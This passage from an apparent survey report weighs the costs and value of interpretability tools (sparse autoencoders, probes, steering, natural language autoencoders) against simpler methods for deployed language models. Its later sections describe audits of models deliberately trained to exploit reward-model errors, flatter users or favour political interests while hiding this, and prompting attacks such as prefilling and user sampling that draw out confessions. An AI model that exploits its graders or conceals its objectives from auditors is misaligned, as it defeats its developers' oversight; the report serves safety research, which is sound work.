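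Simplified models still take labour to interpret. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, although they had chosen tasks that looked simple and models designed to be readable. They spent part of that time removing components that the software had failed to delete, and part running experiments to check their descriptions. They note that an earlier method built on SAE features could explain behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Circuits of that size are too large for an engineer to check by hand during an incident.

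Software can automate some of the search, but testing connections one at a time soon takes a lot of computation. Two layers with 65,536 SAE features each have about 4.3 billion possible connections between them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats the size of these dictionaries as the main obstacle and proposes CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections from data. The method finds one circuit for a whole task, so an engineer who needs to explain a single bad answer would still want a graph for that prompt.

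### Labelling features by machine

An SAE with a million features is of little use until somebody knows what the features represent, and that is too many for people to label. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published software that has a language model write a short description of each feature. The software scores each description by testing how well a model can use it to pick out passages that activate the feature.

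EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Much of the saving came from scoring the labels by having a model answer yes-or-no questions, which took fewer than 800 prompt tokens per feature. Previously, the model had to predict the feature's strength at every token, which took about 24,000.

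| Task, per million features (July 2024 prices) | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring, new method | $125 | $2,540 |
| Scoring, older method | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At these prices, describing and scoring the first Gemma Scope's 30 million features would have cost about $8,600 with the cheaper model and $178,000 with Sonnet. The scoring prices cover only five test passages per feature, which is too few for a reliable score. EleutherAI found that many descriptions failed a harder test, in which a model wrote new sentences from the description and the researchers checked whether those sentences activated the feature. The text that activated some features had no clear pattern, and those features could be explained only by their effect on the analysed model's next word.

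There is less price information for 2026. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, wrote in May that labelling with a leading model can be expensive and that scoring costs even more. Its staff sometimes got reasonable labels from a cheaper model by feeding SAE features directly into Anthropic's NLA for Gemma, but they had not tested this systematically and gave no prices.

Automated analysis also creates some work for people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check each NLA description for evaluation awareness. Before relying on it, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and its grades matched theirs 97% of the time. They checked 22 automated audit reports in a similar way, changing the automatic grader's instructions until its grades matched their own. A company would need to repeat such checks for each new kind of fault it wanted the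 grader to detect.

### Keeping the tools working

Further training can shift a model's activations, so a tool built for the old version may no longer work. A probe that reads the wrong direction can miss harmful requests without an error message. The developer therefore needs to test the tool on a set of cases with known answers after every update, even if it turns out to need no repair. Refitting a probe takes little computing or labour as long as the labelled texts still represent what users send.

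SAEs don't always need to be replaced. McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs for each base model, the version before chat training, and trained them further on conversations from the chat version. They cite earlier Google DeepMind work in which most features survived the change from base to chat model. A surviving feature can keep its label, which saves some labelling work. A new generation of models takes more work, and Google DeepMind produced a whole new set of tools when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

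NLAs may also keep working after smaller model updates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build theirs from early training versions of Claude. These NLAs seemed to work on related versions, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Circuit findings are harder to carry over, because a researcher has to check whether the new model still performs the same computation. A company that updates its model every month could have to repeat those hours of work after each update.

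Storage is another continuing cost. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to save activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Storing them still saved money because the team trained many SAEs on the same data, and keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Reading the data fast enough was also difficult, so they had to build a system of shared servers to supply several training jobs at once.

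A deployed product would reuse its activations less often. In the example model, one activation takes 32 kilobytes at the precision that Lieberum and colleagues used, about 8,000 times as much as the text of the token. At a billion tokens a day, storing the activations would take about 33 terabytes per layer each day. For most incident investigations, it should be cheaper to keep the text and the old model weights and recompute the activations when needed. Stored activations also need the same protection as private conversations, since NLA descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it.

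### Access, expertise and effects on the product

Customers with only black-box access usually cannot get this analysis, however much they are willing to pay. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because outside researchers find it hard to build on SAEs for private models.

A company that runs an open model can avoid much of the fixed cost. Google DeepMind's tools are free to download, and Neuronpedia hosts middle-layer SAEs for several Qwen models and for Olmo 3 32B. It also offers NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and up to 16 tokens per request. Those limits are high enough for examining a few transcripts but far too low for monitoring a product. A company that has trained the model further on its own data also has to check that the public tools still work on the retrained model.

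Expertise is harder to share. Anthropic describes the output of SAEs and circuit tracing as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". An engineer without that training can read an NLA's description, but needs some experience to know which parts to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur over several tokens than to specific details.

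Steering takes little computing, only one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers at every steered layer. Unlike tools that only read activations, though, it can make the model's answers worse. In the carrot couplet, for example, steering towards a mouse sometimes produced "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered evaluation awareness, they used a strength they had found generally kept answers coherent. In another small test, they steered a model's representation of which numbers would earn a reward, and it still answered with numbers every time. The damage therefore depends on the direction and strength of steering, and a company would have to repeat its ordinary quality tests for each setting it planned to use.

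Editing a model through an SAE can also make the model less capable. If an engineer replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the model loses whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. Lieberum and colleagues found that this increased the model's prediction error more in the residual stream, which carries information between all the layers, than in the output of a single attention or feed-forward block.

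### How costs change as models grow

A probe adds proportionally less computation as a model gets deeper or wider. A standard transformer, the type of network these models use, has roughly 12 × L × d² weights, where L is the number of layers and d is the width. A probe at one layer has only d weights, or about 1/(12 × L × d) of that total.

An SAE's share of a forward pass depends on the size of its dictionary. If the dictionary has k features for every number in the activation, the encoder has k × d² weights and takes k/(12 × L) of a forward pass. In the earlier example k is 8, so an encoder at every layer would take about 8/12 of a forward pass at any model size, close to the 61% calculated above. The share would rise if larger models represented so many more concepts that the dictionary had to grow faster than the width. An NLA that writes 150 tokens with a copy of the model always takes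 about 150 passes, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the compute needed to run the model. The compute needed to produce activations for training an SAE grows in the same way.

Better methods have reduced some of the expense and computation. EleutherAI's software made labelling far cheaper, and McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation for tools that span many layers. They also shortened training by starting those tools from already trained single-layer SAEs. Shared tools spread the fixed cost over many users, but only for open models.

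Human effort is harder to predict. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that researchers might need AI assistance to extend circuit tracing to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning. Gao and colleagues also expect to need automation for larger circuits, and say that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, cheaper computing would produce more graphs, but people would still have to interpret them.

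## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) costs far more to build than a linear probe, so a developer needs a reason to choose it. Researchers can look for one by running a controlled comparison, in which they apply the interpretability method and a simpler method to the same task and dataset and score both in the same way.

The comparison is fair only if researchers put similar effort into both methods and don't use the test data to choose between them. A researcher who tries 50 SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will probably find one that beats the other method by luck.

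Most of the detection studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of harmful requests, AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Detecting harmful requests

The best-known comparison comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to do best on data unlike the training data. A linear probe has a weight for every number in the activation, so it can fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features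 is less able to do this, provided the SAE has features for the concepts that make a request harmful.

The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks left out of training and new innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

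The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features separated them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

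Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test examples and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information about harmful intent, which mattered mainly for the unfamiliar examples.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer", though it did not call them useless. It gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results, both its own and other groups'. This was an early step toward its later change of strategy.

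Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better probes, because the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts is a claim about classifiers, not SAEs. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find it. Marks also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. On that view, the result counts against the need for interpretability on this task, not only against SAEs. The label makes little difference to a company that runs its own model, because either way it gets a very accurate detector that needs almost no compute.

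### A wider test on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers. They tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

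The researchers treated the available methods as arrows in a quiver. For each task, an imaginary practitioner picks whichever method does best on a validation set, and the researchers then score that choice on separate test data:

benefit of SAEs = test score when choosing from all methods − test score when choosing from the rivals only

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. At least some of those probes must have scored best on the validation data by luck.

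In theory, SAEs were more likely to help when data was poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training sets to as few as two examples and, in other tests, made one answer as rare as 5%. The practitioner then chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful average benefit. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels, and separately tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples. The practitioner can't use a validation set to choose a method in those two conditions, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

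One of the failures occurred because an SAE feature for "living room" didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature scored 0.99 at finding English sentences that contained the phrase, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. A company that used such a feature to monitor a multilingual product could easily miss the problem if it tested only in English.

These results conflicted with a 2024 report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues identified a possible reason, which was that the report had compared SAE probes with a weak baseline. The Anthropic researchers had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and had done the same with each number in the raw activations. That works badly for raw activations because their individual numbers have no particular meaning. On 60 of the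 datasets, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when both kinds of probe read only the last token. Taking the highest value over the whole text raised their win rate to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read the whole text, through a small attention mechanism that learns which tokens matter.

The same group had published more encouraging results a few months earlier, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their findings as "now substantially more negative". Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the probes improved slightly with newer designs, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

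### Steering a model towards a concept

Detection uses an SAE only to read a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which changes them, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the examples, and the supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

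In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 3 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0, as when a model writes about the bridge but ignores the question.

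| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

These are averages over both models. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

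Prompting was by far the best steering method, and its lead was wider on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE features scored below 0.2 on both. Wu and colleagues concluded that activation steering still performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, though ReFT-r1 had narrowed the gap.

The linear probe nearly matched the best method at detection but was worse than the SAE at steering. A probe can detect information that the model's later layers hardly use, so a direction that works well for monitoring may not work for steering.

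The two SAE rows show how much detection depended on the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many features were therefore better than their labels suggested. Even so, they did only about as well as a classifier that counts words, and steering didn't improve.

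Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reopened the question in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features for Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and seldom active in others, removed those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the 11 forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

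That comparison somewhat favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods were tested on the same concepts. SAE steering was nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but it scored clearly lower overall, where fluency and following the instruction also count. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think this makes it less useful in production. Their result strengthens the case for SAE features as a research tool, but a company that can write a prompt still has little reason to steer with SAE features.

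### Why an unsupervised dictionary can lose to a probe

A linear probe and an SAE learn to do different things. If x is an activation and y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), a probe chooses its weights w to make the prediction from w·x match y as often as possible. An SAE learns a reconstruction x̂ by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets the penalty for using more features. The label y doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The SAE has no reason to preserve what distinguishes harmful requests unless that also helps it to reconstruct activations.

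Suppose that the direction for harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a model's activations. An SAE that left it out would lose only 0.1% of its reconstruction score, and might reconstruct activations better by using its few active features for grammar or topic. But a probe might be unable to detect harmful intent without that direction. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information about the label that the activation lacks.

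The concept may also be spread over many features, as "living room" apparently was across languages. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that harmful intent depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples and isn't a simple combination of a few concepts. A probe can fit that judgement by combining thousands of weak signals, but not if it is limited to 20 features.

Discarding information can still help when labels are scarce, because there is less noise to fit. That was the original argument for SAEs, but experiments with very small training sets didn't support it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features, if such features exist, might offer only a mild advantage.

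### Discovery instead of detection

SAEs' defenders can reply that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the detection and steering studies all began with a named concept. In their view, SAEs are most useful for questions whose answer is a concept the researcher couldn't have named beforehand, such as "What makes people click on a headline?" The concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise.

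Their best evidence is an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who trained an SAE on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, picked out the features that predicted a target such as the number of clicks, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. In a controlled comparison, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than rival methods, which included prompting a language model and counting word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

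Peng and colleagues also cite the rhyming couplet example, in which Anthropic's researchers found a "rabbit" feature active before the model began the second line and confirmed its role by intervening on it. In another case, researchers applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chat models. They found that raters tended to prefer toxic responses and to mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer could respond by repairing the data.

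An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work than in monitoring, because a researcher with a candidate concept can label the headlines for it directly and check whether it predicts clicks. That check still works if the feature missed half of the relevant headlines, whereas a monitor that missed half of the harmful requests would be useless.

The reply explains the negative results well, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery in a deployed model. The headlines example is a data analysis problem, and the couplet example didn't compare SAEs with another method. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods on a kind of discovery, the simpler one did about as well. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text led them to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset had many wrong labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels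 they checked. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the most informative SAE features responded to punctuation, because the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop. The researchers could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the passages where it scored highest.

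In both cases, the researchers tried the simpler method after the SAE had shown them what to look for, which gave the simpler method an advantage. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels.

Marks sees a further use for interpretability, separate from discovery and ordinary detection, when a developer knows exactly what is wrong but has no data that isolates the problem. In one experiment, Marks and other researchers had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by using gender. They had no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, so they read the descriptions of SAE features and switched off the features about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this as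 a sign that the task was easier than it had looked, and still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument won't persuade someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts. Much of the daily work of running a product involves known concepts. Even a new fault found with an SAE is known from then on, so the developer can collect examples and train a probe to detect it.

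### Probes as a training reward

Some of the more promising results from 2026 come from using probes in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used them to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. All the researchers work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, so these are a vendor's own results.

Prasad and colleagues' system monitors Gemma 3 12B as it writes long factual answers. One probe marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. All the probes were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when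 it checked the original claims. Scoring a correction with a probe costs about one-ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, with no loss on standard benchmarks. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model avoided 10 without help. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35, and the corrections resolved 13 more, leaving 42. To get this result, the system generated 32 versions of each correction and kept the one with the highest probe score.

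A company that shipped the trained model without the probes would therefore get about 10% fewer hallucinations. The original model, with no extra training but with the probes and inserted corrections, had about 31% fewer, so monitoring and correction alone produced a little over half of the total effect. Prasad and colleagues also report that their method compared favourably with the obvious black-box alternative of asking the original model to judge its own claims in words.

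A model trained against a probe may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the original, unchanged model on each correction and applying the probes to its activations, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. It might still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

This result supports using a model's internals, but it does not strengthen the case for SAEs. The probes learned from labelled examples of a known problem, the setting where probes had already outperformed SAEs.

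### Web agents that invent page elements

Researchers can also try several methods on one practical fault. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks on websites. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live sites and gave it a list of the available actions at every step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

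A linear probe could predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering was even more successful. The researchers took the direction learned by a probe trained on activations from just before the model named the page element, and pushed the activations towards the "valid" side.

| Change to the model | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
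| Steering along the probe's direction | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the action list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Strengthening layer 22's attention heads and weakening three feed-forward blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |

If those rates held across all the agent's actions, steering would cut the share that were invented from 32.6% to about 9.5%. But at double the best strength, steering fixed no errors and broke almost every valid action. The same direction also fixed far fewer errors when the researchers rewrote the prompt's list of actions, originally in a data format called JSON, as a numbered list. The probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as the error.

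Aghzal and colleagues learned much less from their attempts to explain the fault. When they decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, they saw it converge on generic labels such as "Search" or "Find", as if it were predicting what a website would offer, but they couldn't find a circuit responsible for this. Strengthening a single feed-forward block did produce invalid actions, but these were often nonsense strings, whereas the model's usual invalid actions were plausible. Disrupting the action list showed that the list influenced the choice of "Search", but not which properties of the list mattered. In about half of the valid steps, the model could also have copied the element from its record of earlier actions.

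The standard way to isolate a cause is to compare two nearly identical prompts, one that produces the fault and one that doesn't. The researchers tried to create such pairs by removing the model's chosen action from the list. The model invented an action in only 38% of those cases, and one step later the two runs were usually on different parts of the website. A pretrained SAE didn't help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

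The analysis did lead to a partial fix, but the fix came from a probe and didn't require an explanation. Aghzal and colleagues also didn't compare steering with the most obvious alternative, which is to check whether the chosen action is on the list. A few lines of code could catch every invented action this way and prompt the model to choose again. The probe can give a warning earlier, but that helps little when the action is only a line or two long. An action counted as "fixed" also only has to exist on the page, so it may not bring the agent any closer to finding the car.

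### Problems nobody thought to test for

Every controlled comparison requires researchers to define a problem in advance, collect labelled examples of it and decide how to score the methods. A linear probe can be trained on those same labelled examples. The design therefore favours simple methods however researchers run the experiment, and it can't measure the value of finding a fault that nobody has yet identified.

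That value depends on how often a search of the model's internals would reveal a serious fault that the planned tests would miss, and on how much harm finding it would prevent. Searches that found one dangerous fault in 100 releases might be well worth their cost, but they would look like a waste of money in almost any benchmark. Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's value comes from finding such faults. Marks puts it at only about 35%, and suspects that Nanda and others on the DeepMind team would put it close to 100%.

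The DeepMind experiment contains a small example. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, and one of them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by learning to tell questions from instructions. The team removed such differences before running the comparison, and isn't sure it would have noticed this one with linear probes alone unless it had read through the examples. The linear probe was then trained on the cleaner data and scored 0.999. The comparison's scores don't reflect the SAE's role in finding the problem, which may well have improved the linear probe's result.

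## Audits of models with a deliberately planted flaw

A controlled comparison can't show how often a search would find a fault nobody had thought to test for, but researchers can imitate that situation with two groups of people. One group trains a hidden fault into a model. The other group, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it with a given set of tools. Repeating the exercise with different tools can show which ones help.

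Auditors of an ordinary model cannot tell how many problems they missed. When researchers plant a flaw, they know what there is to find and can measure how often auditors miss it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI agents have begun to replace human investigators in these audits. People can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the flaw, and there are too few expert auditors for a large experiment. An AI agent can start again from the same point as often as the researchers like.

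### The 2025 auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues described the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The training had two stages, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second, Marks's team trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

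The investigators had to find the common cause of the habits, which matters more in practice than any single one, because a developer who noticed the chocolate and trained it away would leave the others in place. A later replication of the model also exploited reward-model preferences that the researchers had left out of that second stage.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". When Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same text as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the fictional study. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding training documents that revealed the objective.

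A single agent won the auditing game in 13% of runs. Bricken and colleagues raised this to 42% by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings. If runs were independent, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which run was right. The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may be too high.

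The original model also had a weakness that investigators could exploit without looking inside it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks. Asking the model to write the user's next message revealed information about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples. Asking it to continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. At the higher rate, 20 attempts would produce at least one clue about 91% of the time.

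For the replication, the researchers rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights, and trained it more thoroughly not to confess. Both attacks then failed almost completely. An SAE that had never seen the invented documents contained a relevant feature, which was active when the model acted on many of the preferences and when it processed text about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers aren't sure that finding this feature would have helped an audit team.

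### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, on the 2025 auditing game. The flawed model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the model's odd behaviour came from known errors in reward models, and listing the behaviours wasn't enough.

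Anthropic reports that an auditor with an NLA found the planted flaw 12–15% of the time without seeing any training data. Without an NLA, it found the flaw less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA over the answer and found text that described the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training text didn't mention the fictional study, but its two parts had started as copies of the flawed model, so their weights contained information about the study. A developer could build an NLA from a production model in the same way.

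SAEs trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the auditor identify the cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

Searching the training data was a strong alternative to using the NLA. When the auditor could search only the first-stage text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Auditors with data from every stage did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate. The NLA's value therefore depends on whether the developer has revealing documents and knows where to look for them. Anthropic points out that in practice such documents may be extremely rare or nonexistent. But a fault that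 no document described might also be harder for an NLA to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information in activations may be impossible to verbalise.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

A single flawed model is a narrow test of an auditing tool, because the tool may happen to suit that model. AuditBench has 56 flawed models, each combining one of 14 behaviours with one of two ways of planting it and one of two ways of training the model not to disclose it. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

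Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked. The paper reports that those trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore rewrote the confessions as denials or evasions and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stricter version of this training, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

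AuditBench's automated investigator did best with tools that used unusual prompts and didn't need the audited model's activations. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

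| Tool added to ordinary chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools could also use more compute, because one large call could return up to 12,800 tokens that didn't count towards the investigator's limit.

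The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into the words it would predict. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. After KTO training, the white-box tools lowered the average by three to four percentage points. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

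Some large effects are not visible in the averages. One model argued against AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. SAE features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator identify the behaviour of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated such users.

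A tool may score poorly because of how it was built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt honesty-steering tool with new training examples and a different way of applying the steering direction. On the document-trained models, it found 83–91% of the behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original tool. This roughly matches the best black-box method, scaffolded text completion, on the same kinds of model, but does not show that honesty steering is better. The result also does not show how the rebuilt tool would perform on models trained on conversations, which are harder to audit.

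Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in nearly 600 models derived from the same base model, then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that made each model report what it had learned. With the adapter added to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. The best competing method they tested scored 53%, but scaffolded text completion reached 58.0% in AuditBench's revised results, so the lead may be small. The adapter takes substantial resources to prepare but few to reuse on other models from the same base. It requires access to the weights but doesn't explain the model's computation. With the adapter, the replica of the 2025 model admitted to 16 of the 52 preferences, up from two before, but never to the objective behind them.

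### Why a good signal may not help the investigator

AuditBench also tested each tool without the investigator. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's outputs contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well here often made little difference in a full audit. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this tool-to-agent gap to three problems in the transcripts.

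Investigators often left useful tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Investigators given this tool found certain behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the scaffolded version exposed the same behaviours reliably. Investigators given prefilling often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it generated varied prompts without relying on the investigator's judgement.

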